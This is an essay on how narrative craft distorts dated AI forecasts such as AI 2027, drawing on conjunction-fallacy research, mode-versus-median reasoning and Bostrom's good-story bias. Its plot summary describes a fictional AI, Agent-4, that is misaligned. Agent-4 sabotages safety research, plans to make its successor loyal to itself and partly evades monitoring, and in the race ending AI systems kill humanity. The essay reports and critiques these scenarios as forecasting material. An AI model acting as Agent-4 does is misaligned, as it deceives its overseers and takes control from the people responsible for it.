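# How the Requirements of Storytelling Shape AI Forecasts

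## What dated AI narratives are and how they are written

A dated AI narrative is a story about future AI development that gives dates for its events. The writer starts from the present, moves forward by months or years, and states at each step what AI systems can do, how companies and governments respond, and what follows. Most lead up to superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Few people write these narratives, but they reach a large audience. The best known, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), has had millions of readers, including US Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

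As a forecast, a dated AI narrative should match what happens. To work as a story, it also needs a central actor, rising conflict, a turning point, and an ending. The most likely future may not meet any of these craft requirements, so a writer who wants both an accurate forecast and a working story has to decide repeatedly what to do when the two conflict.

### Where the genre begins and ends

An early workshop shows how these narratives differ from ordinary fiction. In June 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo and Katja Grace organised an online event for AI Impacts, a small group that tries to forecast the future of AI. Participants wrote "vignettes", short histories of the future. In the announcement, Kokotajlo (2021) told them they needed neither literary merit nor realistic views. They were to write a plausible history, read everyone else's, criticise the implausible parts and revise. *Vignettes Workshop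 (AI Impacts)* gives "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" as a sample objection. One purpose listed in AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) is to check whether abstract views about AI, especially extinction scenarios, have any plausible concrete version.

In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), an interview by the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo recalls that people took the assignment in very different ways, though he calls his memory of the event rusty. Some, himself included, wrote a timeline that began in the present and attached dates to events. Many others invented a character and wrote about a day in her life, such as a woman in 2035 chatting with her AI husband. A story like this conveys what 2035 might feel like but not how the world got there, so it gives readers hardly anything to check before that year. A timeline describes the events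 along the way, which readers can check as each date passes.

Dated AI narratives are better defined by their form than by intention, because a reader can check whether a story has dates but not what its author intended. Intention is surely part of what sets them apart from other fiction, and it is the distinction Kokotajlo draws. He told Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would actually happen.

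A dated narrative describes a sequence of events, usually without giving a probability, whereas a bare probability such as "a 20% chance of superintelligence by 2030" doesn't describe how the outcome would come about. Recommendations are harder to distinguish from forecasts because a plan can also describe what governments and companies do, step by step. But a forecaster claims that the sequence is likely, while a planner claims that it is desirable and feasible enough to aim for. A planner may write the plan simply because an event in it looks improbable.

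### The main works

Kokotajlo wrote the first of them, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), for the workshop. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 on top of it, and repeated the process. The post stops at 2026. He had meant to go on to advanced AI and beyond but "chickened out", he admitted four years later in an introduction that Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted there. The post is a dated chronicle with almost no plot, which makes it a useful comparison for later narratives.

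The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded after leaving his job as a governance researcher at OpenAI, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* follows its story to a conclusion, with two alternative endings. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a story in the middle of the book, a fictional company trains an AI system called Sable and loses control of it, and humanity dies out. Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as one way this could happen and don't claim that events will follow that particular course.

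The fourth work, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a plan that Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", but it still contains a forecast of the future that the plan is meant to avert. Thomas Larsen, who worked on both *AI 2040* and *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world is "currently on track for this really scary status quo".

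### The plot of *AI 2027*

OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, concentrates on building AI systems that are good at AI research, so that each one speeds up work on the next. By early 2026, Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. China, short of chips, merges its AI research into a collective around a fictional company called DeepCent, and in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, running in 200,000 copies, and by June the company makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. In September it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research but misaligned, meaning that the goals it picked up in training differ from the ones OpenBrain intended. Agent-4 sabotages safety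 research that might expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's monitoring finds only circumstantial evidence of this. In October a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the White House sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain's leadership to oversee the company. With DeepCent two months behind, the committee must choose between carrying on with Agent-4 and falling back on a weaker system, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on and AI systems eventually kill humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it rebuilds its AI on a design that humans can monitor, and a small group of humans stays in control.

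### What kind of guess the story is

The scenario is presented as a best guess, which for a date could mean either the most likely year (the mode) or the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened (the median). For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give an AI milestone an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 7% in 2030, with the other 44% spread thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, because that is the year the cumulative probability passes 50%. Either would be an honest answer to "when do you expect it?", though they are three years apart. Gaps like this are normal in forecasts of dates, because a milestone can't arrive before today but can be decades late.

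In the notes to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the scenario shows "something like our mode" and that the authors' medians for human-level AI were somewhat later. Alexander (2025) subtitled his announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The main text of *AI 2027*, however, describes the pace of events within 2027 as roughly a median guess. In that one year, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outclassing all humans at everything, though the text allows that this could happen about five times faster or slower.

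There is no well-defined median future, because complete futures with wars, elections and product launches can't be put in a single order the way dates can. Kokotajlo nevertheless subtitled *What 2026 looks like* "Daniel's median future". He explains in the post that he knew of no other trajectory that was equally detailed and clearly more plausible to him, which is closer to a mode. This standard is modest and probably the right one, and a trajectory can meet it even if he thinks it very unlikely.

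### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

The 2021 post took Kokotajlo about two months of half-time work. He estimates that *AI 2027* took five people working full time for more than half a year. He told Sun that for the first couple of months he worked only with Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong competitive record. Larsen joined them next, then Jonas Vollmer and Romeo Dean, and towards the end Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*.

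*AI 2027* was drafted one period at a time, much as in 2021. Its authors wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next one, and so on until they reached an ending. "We then scrapped this and did it again," they write. The numerical supplements on the website, on topics such as timelines, computing power and security, were developed alongside the story, with edits going back and forth, rather than completed first and then turned into prose.

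To work out the wilder parts of 2027, the team ran tabletop exercises, role-played simulations in which participants act for companies, governments or AI systems. Each exercise takes four hours and 8 to 14 people. It opens in April 2027 of the scenario, just after the American company has built its superhuman programmer and China has stolen the weights. The team chose that starting point because, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, it is the last moment in the story that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". The team considered using the events of one game as its entire plot, but decided to write its own and borrow ideas from the games. The main page puts the number of exercises behind the scenario at about 25, while the *About Us* page puts it at "more than a dozen" and mentions over 30 runs in all. These figures are compatible, but they show that the team kept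 count loosely.

The draft that became *AI 2027* dates from December 2024. At the end of that month, the team sent it out for its largest round of feedback, and more than 100 people commented. The team spent the next couple of months working through the comments and building the website, while Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it flow and hold readers' attention. The team wrote the second, more hopeful ending after the first and found it harder to write because this time they were steering towards a good outcome.

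### Did the content come before the style?

Kokotajlo told Sun that his team brought Alexander in after writing the scenario, and that its events were their best guess. "We took what we thought would happen and tried to make it engaging," Lifland says in *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (The Star, 2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* column. The project credits the content to Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean, and jokingly attributes "the fun parts of the text" to Alexander and the boring parts to the other four.

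There is no good reason to doubt this account, as far as it goes. All the testimony comes from the team, but more than 100 people had commented on the December draft and could have noticed if the rewrite had changed the plot. The authors' summary simplifies the sequence a little, since Alexander was polishing the text while the others were still making changes in response to comments. The authors also changed the content in response to evidence. In an early draft, a Californian AI safety bill called SB 1047 became law, and they dropped this when the real bill failed.

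The content of the forecast came before the final prose, but it never existed apart from a story. According to the *New York Times* column, the group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions and then brought in a writer, Alexander, to help turn them into a narrative. By Kokotajlo's account, however, they were writing a narrative from the first draft. Alexander told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one of the project's two aims was to have a concrete scenario at all. The four people who chose the events were therefore already deciding what should happen next in a story.

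### Selecting, weighting and altering

Storytelling craft can affect a forecast even when the prose is plain. A writer can select, telling only some of what they expect; weight, giving some parts more room or a better position; or alter, putting in something other than what they think most likely because the story needs it. Only altering produces a bent claim, a forecast claim that differs, for the story's sake, from what its author really expects. Selecting and weighting can still mislead a reader, even if the author would defend each sentence individually.

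Kokotajlo and Lifland are unusually frank about such choices in their notes to *AI 2027*. They write that they expect the leading company to release models more often than every eight months, but skip the incremental releases for brevity. Skipping them is harmless as an abridgement, but a reader who remembers only Agent-1 to Agent-4 will picture progress as a few large jumps. The *New York Times* column raises a bigger worry of the same sort, that a dramatic story may miss the "more boring outcomes" in which AI mostly behaves itself.

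What the story emphasizes is easiest to see in how AI 2027 treats jobs. The main text of the October 2027 chapter describes anger at AI and gives job loss as one reason many legislators want to stop it. A note gives the milder figures. AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but it has created new ones, and unemployment is up one point, well within its historic range.

Showing that the story altered a forecast is harder. AI 2027 includes several details that the authors admit they chose only because a story has to be specific. One is the type of contract between OpenBrain and the Department of Defense, which they are "not at all confident" is the likeliest, but nothing later depends on it. The discovery of Agent-4's scheming matters far more. In the main text the authors write "It gets caught," but in the note they call it "very plausible" that such scheming would go unnoticed.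 The discovery is a plot-bearing claim, meaning that the later events could not happen without it. The memo, the leak, the uproar and the committee all follow from it, and without it nobody in October 2027 would have had a decision to make, so the story could not have branched into its two endings. Whether it is also a bent claim, one changed to suit the plot, depends on the odds the authors would have given it outside the story. The note doesn't include those odds, and "very plausible" leaves room for discovery to be the likelier outcome.

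## Why a convincing story is not the same as a probable one

*AI 2027* reaches its two endings through a theft, a discovery, a leak and a committee decision. A reader who finds each of these events believable will probably find the story believable too, especially after seeing how one leads to the next. But the story comes true only if all of them happen, so each added event makes it less likely.

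### What each added claim costs

Claims joined by "and" form a conjunction, which can never be more probable than the least probable claim in it. It is usually a good deal less probable than that, and the product rule says by how much:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule multiplies the chance of the first claim by the chance of the second if the first comes true, then by the chance of the third if the first two come true, and so on through the list.

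Suppose a story makes ten claims, and its author gives each one an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that the first two are both true is 64%. For the first five it is 33%, and for all ten it is about 11%. The author could defend any single step, since each is four times as likely to happen as not, but the odds against the whole story are about eight to one.

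Suppose the outcome readers care about, such as a catastrophe, needs only the first three claims, and the other seven describe incidental details. The chance of those three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The author can therefore call the story improbable and its outcome more likely than not without contradiction. To judge the outcome, a reader has to work out which claims it depends on, which is hard in a well-made story because every detail seems to matter.

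The result of this calculation depends heavily on judging each claim's probability "given all the claims before it". In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "a house of improbable longshots". He supposed that it needs eight critical conditions and gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous. Multiplying these gave him about 4 in 100 billion. For simplicity, he treated the conditions as independent, meaning that if one came true, the odds of the others would not change.

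The eight conditions clearly aren't independent. Most of the surprising developments in *AI 2027* follow from AI systems becoming very good at AI research, and once Agent-3 exists, Agent-4 is no longer so unlikely. If the first condition kept its 5% and each of the other seven had a 50% chance once the earlier ones held, the product would be about 1 in 2,560, ten million times Marcus's figure. Nobody measured these numbers either, but a result that can change this much when one assumption changes shouldn't persuade anyone just because it is small.

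Marcus also treats delay in two different ways. He writes that if any of the longshots misses its date, the whole timeline moves back, which is a reason to expect the same events later. But when he multiplies the probabilities, he counts the same delay as failure. That is fair if the question is whether the story will unfold on schedule, but someone worried about superintelligence mostly wants to know whether it is coming at all. Marcus is much less dismissive on a question closer to that one. He doubts that human-level AI will arrive within three years but says he can't promise that it won't within ten.

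### Why detail persuades

If extra claims make a story less probable, readers should trust a detailed story less than a sparse one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often do the reverse. Their best-known experiment, which Marcus cites against *AI 2027*, describes a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They argue that people judge how well each option fits Linda instead of how many cases it covers. When they described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked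 the options correctly.

Plots depend more on causes than on character sketches, so experiments on causal explanations are more relevant here. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a Mr F. had been picked at random from a health survey of men. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second statement has to be less probable, but 58% of the students chose it. In another version, the second statement said that Mr F. had had a heart attack and that an unrelated Mr G. was over 55. Errors fell to 29% in this version, which had just as much detail but no longer used age to help explain the heart attack.

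Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another problem, students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. In one group, 23% ranked the statement that he had killed an employee above the statement that he was a drug addict. In another group, the first statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, and 50% ranked it higher. Thriller writers look for motives that explain an act well, seem fairly likely in themselves, and wouldn't have occurred to people unprompted. Tversky and Kahneman concluded from this and similar problems that such motives tend to make the act seem more probable.

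Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman gave questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were analysts employed by industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. These averages are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating. The forecasters gave the narrower event more than three times the probability of the broader one.

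Other questions produced smaller gaps in the same direction. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. A few months earlier, 245 Canadian students had put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

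Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely the break in relations would be if the invasion took place, and that they then don't reduce this higher figure enough for the chance that there will be no invasion. In terms of the product rule, people use P(A₂ | A₁) in place of the product. A dated AI narrative makes this mistake easy at every step. By the time readers reach October 2027, they have accepted the events of September as background and judge only whether October's events follow from them.

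### When detail is information

The Istanbul result doesn't show that any forecaster gave contradictory answers, because none of them saw both questions. Perhaps those who saw the bare question didn't think of Poland, while those who read about an invasion realised that relations could break down more easily than they would otherwise have thought. In that case the second group learned something from the detail, and the 0.14% estimate was too low. The experiment can't rule this out, but the two estimates are still in the wrong order. Anyone who raises their estimate after thinking about Poland has to raise their estimate for a suspension from any cause to at least the same level.

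Writers of AI scenarios do sometimes learn things this way. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo gives an example from the role-played exercises behind *AI 2027*. Somebody proposed using very capable AI systems to build a working lie detector. A treaty between rival countries would be much easier to enforce if both leaders had to sit in front of it every day and say whether they knew of any cheating. Kokotajlo says his team hadn't been thinking about this until it came up in the game. A forecaster who hears the idea can reasonably raise the odds of a treaty, but a treaty by any route must still be more likely than the full sequence of detector, daily interviews and treaty.

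Tversky and Kahneman say scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object only to using scenarios as the main way to assess probabilities.

Gigerenzer (1991), a psychologist and persistent critic of this line of research, writes of "so-called biases" and denies that such answers are errors. People may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", in which case their answer could be reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by asking a new group to rate each statement separately on a scale, which removes the reason for reading it that way, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. They also asked physicians to rank lists of symptoms. In direct comparisons, the physicians ranked a pair of symptoms above the less likely symptom in the pair 91% of the time on average. Of the 62 physicians asked how they had understood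 the question, 60 said they had read it as Tversky and Kahneman meant it.

The error rate depends heavily on the format. When students chose which statement about Linda to bet on, 56% got it wrong, compared with 85% when they judged probability. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the error rate was 36% on the version with the rating scale. People do better when something helps them notice that one event contains the other. In a long narrative, the claims are pages apart, and nothing prompts the reader to compare "the company catches its AI scheming" with "the company catches its AI scheming, and an employee leaks the memo".

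### Futures that add up to more than 100%

Imagining several detailed futures can lead people to give them probabilities that are too high in total. Scenario consultants have business managers imagine a range of such futures to make them less sure of the one they expect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the technique on political experts and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to the economics blog Econlib (2006), the experts worked through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they must when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

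The experts found every future easier to believe, but they didn't lower their estimates for the others to compensate, so the probabilities added up to more than 100%. Scaling them back to 100% would mean cutting a 30% estimate for one version of the break-up to 19%. The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because it raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen.

Tetlock calls open-minded forecasters "foxes" and those who reason from one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes generally forecast better than hedgehogs, but in this exercise the foxes who specialised in the topic inflated their estimates the most. Hedgehogs protected themselves by dismissing odd possibilities, though that isn't a good general policy. In related work on historical reasoning, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* that experts with strong theoretical commitments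 were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly gone another way.

Kokotajlo favours showing people a whole tree of scenarios, which he told Sun would dispel the illusion that any one of them was certain. It probably would, but judging by Tetlock's experts, people might then believe too much in all of the branches at once and too little in the futures nobody had written up. The branches therefore need probabilities that add up to 100%, including some for "none of these".

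Tversky and Kahneman also describe another reason people underestimate the probability of futures that a scenario leaves out. Scenarios favour outcomes that come about through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. A slowdown in AI progress could begin with a shortage of electricity, a disappointing training run, a war, or investors losing confidence. Each might seem too unlikely to write about, but together they could still be more likely than the smooth advance that the scenario describes.

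### What makes a future feel realistic

Readers also bring expectations from other stories. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), supposes that films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are "plausible and realistic". If so, we will overestimate how likely the futures that make good stories are, because they are familiar, a tendency he calls "good-story bias". His example is humanity suddenly going extinct without a successor. This may be much more probable than human heroes repelling an army of robots, but it would make a dull film, so hardly anyone films it and we come to think of it as far-fetched. He recommends moving some belief from dramatic hypotheses to boring ones.

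Bostrom offers this as a conjecture and reports no experiment that measures the bias. He also calls the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous. The idea is still a useful warning, but a boring scenario isn't necessarily a safe one, and Bostrom thought that correcting for the bias might raise the estimate of the total risk of human extinction. Sceptics can use the idea to question the spies and the showdown in *AI 2027*. It is a weaker objection to the ending in which humanity dies without much of a fight, because few film studios would choose that ending.

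Treating a story as evidence is a cruder mistake, which Yudkowsky named in the title of his 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. Testing a real AI system provides information because the result can surprise everyone, whereas a fictional AI betrays its makers because the author decided it would. The betrayal can illustrate an argument, but it isn't evidence for it. This is true even of a carefully researched scenario such as *AI 2027*. Any support it has comes from the trends and reasoning behind it, which would be just as strong or weak without the plot.

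Eighteen years after that essay, Yudkowsky had co-written a story with Soares. *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains their choices. They call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They expect the real future to be full of messy, accidental details that would make a story hard to follow and less convincing. They ask readers to imagine explaining social media, globalization and obesity to someone in 1925, when most people had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator. An accurate account would have sounded absurd. They also set their story close to the present, mainly because that is easier to write.

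"Plausible" here means "easy to believe", and a plausible story can be unrealistic even when its author is trying to be accurate. Imagine 100 possible surprises, each with an independent 5% chance of happening. For any particular surprise, the better bet is to leave it out. A writer who makes that bet all 100 times will describe a future with no surprises, which has about a 0.6% chance of happening. On average, five of the surprises will happen, so the surprise-free story is not typical, even though it is the mode, meaning it is more probable than any other single story.

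Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange things to happen but don't know which ones. They aren't hiding a stranger sequence of events that they think is more likely, so it would be harsh to call their story's tidiness a distortion. Readers still need to be warned that the smoothness that makes the story convincing is the feature Yudkowsky and Soares least expect to see in real life.

### When many paths lead to one ending

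Forecasters who write these narratives reply that they never claimed to know the exact path. Kokotajlo told Sun that the chance of his exact scenario happening is "extremely small" and shrinks with each added claim, but he expects reality to resemble it broadly. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that when almost all paths lead to the same endpoint, the endpoint is predictable even if the path isn't. For example, a spectator can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without predicting a single move.

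To show how much could vary, they sketch three other ways their story might have begun. In one, a breakthrough in learning or memory makes AI systems far more general. In another, progress stalls for years until researchers find a better algorithm through continued tinkering. In the third, AI spreads gradually through the economy without any breakthrough, people patch problems as they appear, and on an otherwise ordinary day the AI systems become able to push humanity aside if they act together.

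The reply is sound in principle, but whether it works in a given case depends on a calculation that a single story can't supply. The probability of an ending is the probability of each path multiplied by the probability of the ending on that path, added up over all the paths. A forecaster might give 30% to AI research automating itself within a few years, 50% to slow progress over decades, and 20% to a long stall. If the forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe on these paths at 60%, 30% and 5%, the overall chance is 34%. A story set on the first path can at best persuade readers that catastrophe is 60% likely on that path. If they conclude that the future as a whole is that dangerous, their estimate is nearly double the forecaster's.

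"Broad similarity" also needs a definition. Almost any future with powerful AI will resemble *AI 2027* in some respects, because companies will compete and governments will worry. An author who relies on resemblance should say in advance which similarities matter and which differences would make the forecast wrong, because otherwise no outcome could count against it.

Removing a claim from the plot shows which endings depend on it. If OpenBrain never catches Agent-4, the slowdown ending disappears, but the race ending remains possible and, if anything, becomes easier to reach, because Agent-4 can keep making its successor loyal to itself. Doubting a step in the story lowers the probability of the story, but if that step is where humans notice the danger, doubting it makes the bad outcome more likely. The conjunction argument can therefore mislead anyone who uses it for reassurance.

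In the race ending of AI 2027, the takeover has no motive unless Agent-4 is misaligned, and varying the rest of the plot doesn't test that premise. A writer could produce a hundred stories with different companies, countries and inventions, but if every one assumed that AI systems will acquire the wrong goals and the power to act on them, together they would provide no more evidence for that assumption than the first one did. Yudkowsky and Soares think that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, and they are surely right about how readers would react.

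Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed account of how things go. In their experience, the optimistic versions tend to make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. They and their critics disagree mostly about whether those assumptions are unrealistic. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their story can't settle this, and say that their case ultimately rests on the arguments in the first part of their book.

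## How a story's calendar changes the forecast dates

A forecaster can give superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by one year and a 50% chance by another, but a storyteller has to choose a single date. Much of the plot then depends on that date, including how many chips China owns and who is US president.

### What a single date leaves out

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* were much less sure of their dates than a reader of the story would guess. Much of their work concerned the "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The story gives a single month for its arrival, March 2027, but Lifland's forecast at the time, which *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reproduces, had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050.

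The calendar in *AI 2027* gets more precise as the authors get less sure. The early chapters have headings such as "Mid 2025" and "Late 2026", and from January 2027 the story goes month by month. In an expandable box just before that point, the authors explain that their forecast through 2026 is "substantially more grounded" than what follows. Through 2026 they mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 AI starts to have major effects on the speed of AI research, which makes those trends much harder to extend. Monthly chapters make sense for a year in which so much happens, but a reader who skips the box could easily mistake the extra precision for extra confidence.

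Some dates have hardly any forecast behind them. In the race ending, AI systems become superintelligent at the end of 2027 and kill humanity in 2030. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, asked Lifland in *50* (2026) why the AI systems wait more than two years. Lifland replied that he didn't think the team had "thought that much about the exact timing". The team did believe that humans would lose any real chance of regaining control around the end of 2027, and that the AI systems would then wait until they had enough robots, factories and power plants to survive without people. The order of events is a forecast, but the year 2030 is little more than a placeholder, which someone writing down probabilities could have left out.

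On Lifland's view, a sceptical reader can't correct for all this just by moving the whole calendar a few years later. He expects the later stages to go more slowly if the earlier ones come later, so a version of the story set in the 2030s would also have to spread the events of 2027 over a longer period. If AI systems can do all coding within a year, the job evidently didn't take much more computing power or many new ideas, and the rest of the way to superintelligence will probably be short too. The rest will probably be slower if coding takes them ten years.

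### How 2027 stayed in the story

The team originally chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as an AI system better than the top human experts at practically every cognitive task. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland traces both men's forecasts back to 2018. Kokotajlo's median reached 2027 in December 2022 and stayed there for more than two years. Lifland's was 2038 in January 2024, when work began on the first draft. He wrote most of that draft, so he was describing a future in which AGI arrived eleven years earlier than his own median.

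The two forecasts moved closer together during the project. By publication, Lifland had moved his forecast earlier, to 2031, partly because early versions of the team's timelines model gave earlier dates than he had expected. Kokotajlo moved his later, to 2028, in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing for the same supplement. By then the team had circulated the draft that became *AI 2027*.

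In the comments on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a LessWrong post, Kokotajlo wrote that the team then considered moving the story about a year later. He said they decided against it because the rewrite would have taken a lot of extra time and wouldn't really have changed the implications, but that they would have done it if the modelling had made 2027 look implausible. Lifland told Filan that the computing power figures were fairly easy to adjust in a finished draft, but that moving the whole takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have been a lot of work. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, "and because it would be annoying to change".

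The team stated these medians around the time of publication. Jurkovic worked on the timelines supplement but is not an author of the story. Alexander gave only a range for the team members other than Kokotajlo, with no separate figures for himself, Larsen or Dean.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
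| Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| Other team members, including Alexander | Intelligence explosion | Later in the 2020s or early 2030s |

Lifland's figure for the superhuman coder is also later than the ones his models produced. The two models in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave him medians of 2027 and 2028. He added a couple of years by hand because he thought the models might be confused or missing something. (Critics later found real faults in them.)

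The 2027 date isn't strictly a distortion, since Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that forecasts on two prediction platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, also peaked in 2027 or at its very end, with medians in 2031. But the story's date began as a median, and when the evidence moved the forecast, the team kept the year and described it as the mode instead. Somebody starting fresh in April 2025 could have chosen 2027, 2028 or 2031 on the merits. The team already had a finished draft, and 2027 was the only one of those years that required no rewriting.

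The choice matters because the most likely year can still be an unlikely one. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four out of five futures would go more slowly. 2027 could still be the mode. The hypothetical forecaster introduced earlier puts 8% on 2026 and 18% on 2027, so their mode is 2027, but they still see a 74% chance that the event won't happen by the end of that year.

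The team did tell readers that its medians were later than the mode, though not very prominently. Alexander's launch post covers the point in a paragraph. Kokotajlo and Lifland make the distinction in the first note on the site, but the note gives no years, and Kokotajlo later acknowledged that he didn't think it gave his own median of 2028. The team added the distinction to the introduction on 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after publication.

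### Adding up the likeliest steps

If a writer works forward one event at a time, as Kokotajlo did in 2021, and always gives the next event its most likely date, the story will end too early, even if the writer judges every step correctly.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Three stages have to follow one another: AI systems learn to do all of a company's coding, then all of its research, and then to outclass humans at everything. Each stage has a median length of one year. The lengths follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This shape suits durations, because a stage can't take less than no time but can drag on for many times its median. The spread, σ, is 0.8, so a stage has about two chances in three of taking between 0.45 and 2.2 years. Its likeliest length is well below its median:

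mode = median × e^(−σ²) = 1 × e^(−0.64) ≈ 0.53 years

If each of the three stages takes its most likely length, 0.53 years, the total is about 1.6 years. A story that starts in January 2026 would then reach superintelligence in the summer of 2027. But if the three lengths are independent, the median total is about 3.6 years, which falls in August 2029, and the chance of finishing within 1.6 years is less than 5%. The most likely total is also longer, at about two and three-quarter years. Adding the stages' medians instead gives three years, which is closer to the median total but still early.

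The error arises because a stage can finish at most half a year ahead of the writer's schedule but can overrun it by several years. With three stages, there is a 47% chance that at least one takes more than two years.

The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the stages' lengths are independent, which Lifland rejects for AI. At the opposite extreme, one underlying factor makes all three stages equally fast or slow. The total is then three times the length of one stage, with a mode of 1.6 years and a median of 3 years. In that case, a writer who picks the most likely length for each stage arrives at the most likely total, but the median is still almost twice as long. The real relationship is presumably somewhere between these extremes.

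Lifland, for example, told Filan that his median was 2032 for an AI system that fully automates coding and 2035 for AGI. But his median for the time between the two events was only about 1.25 years. A writer who added 1.25 years to 2032 would put AGI in 2033, about two years before Lifland's median. The AI Futures Project found something similar in a later model, where setting every input to its median sometimes produces a date significantly different from the median of many simulated runs.

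Lifland also gave a reason to expect a long tail of late dates in this case. Spending on AI chips and the number of researchers have both been growing at rates that can't last into the 2030s. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time this growth slows, each further step will take longer. The late half of his forecast therefore spreads over many more years than the early half.

*AI 2027* started from Kokotajlo's median for AGI and made the story's steps fit it, rather than getting its year by adding up modes. Its pace for 2027 was also roughly a median guess, give or take a factor of five. The stage-by-stage error therefore explains less about *AI 2027* than it might seem to, and applies better to anyone who copies the method without a separate forecast to check it against.

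That fivefold range isn't symmetrical on a calendar. If the events of 2027 went five times faster, they would take about ten weeks and end less than ten months sooner. If they went five times slower, they would take five years and end four years later. "Our median" may also overstate the team's agreement, since Alexander wrote that he and other members expected automation to go more slowly.

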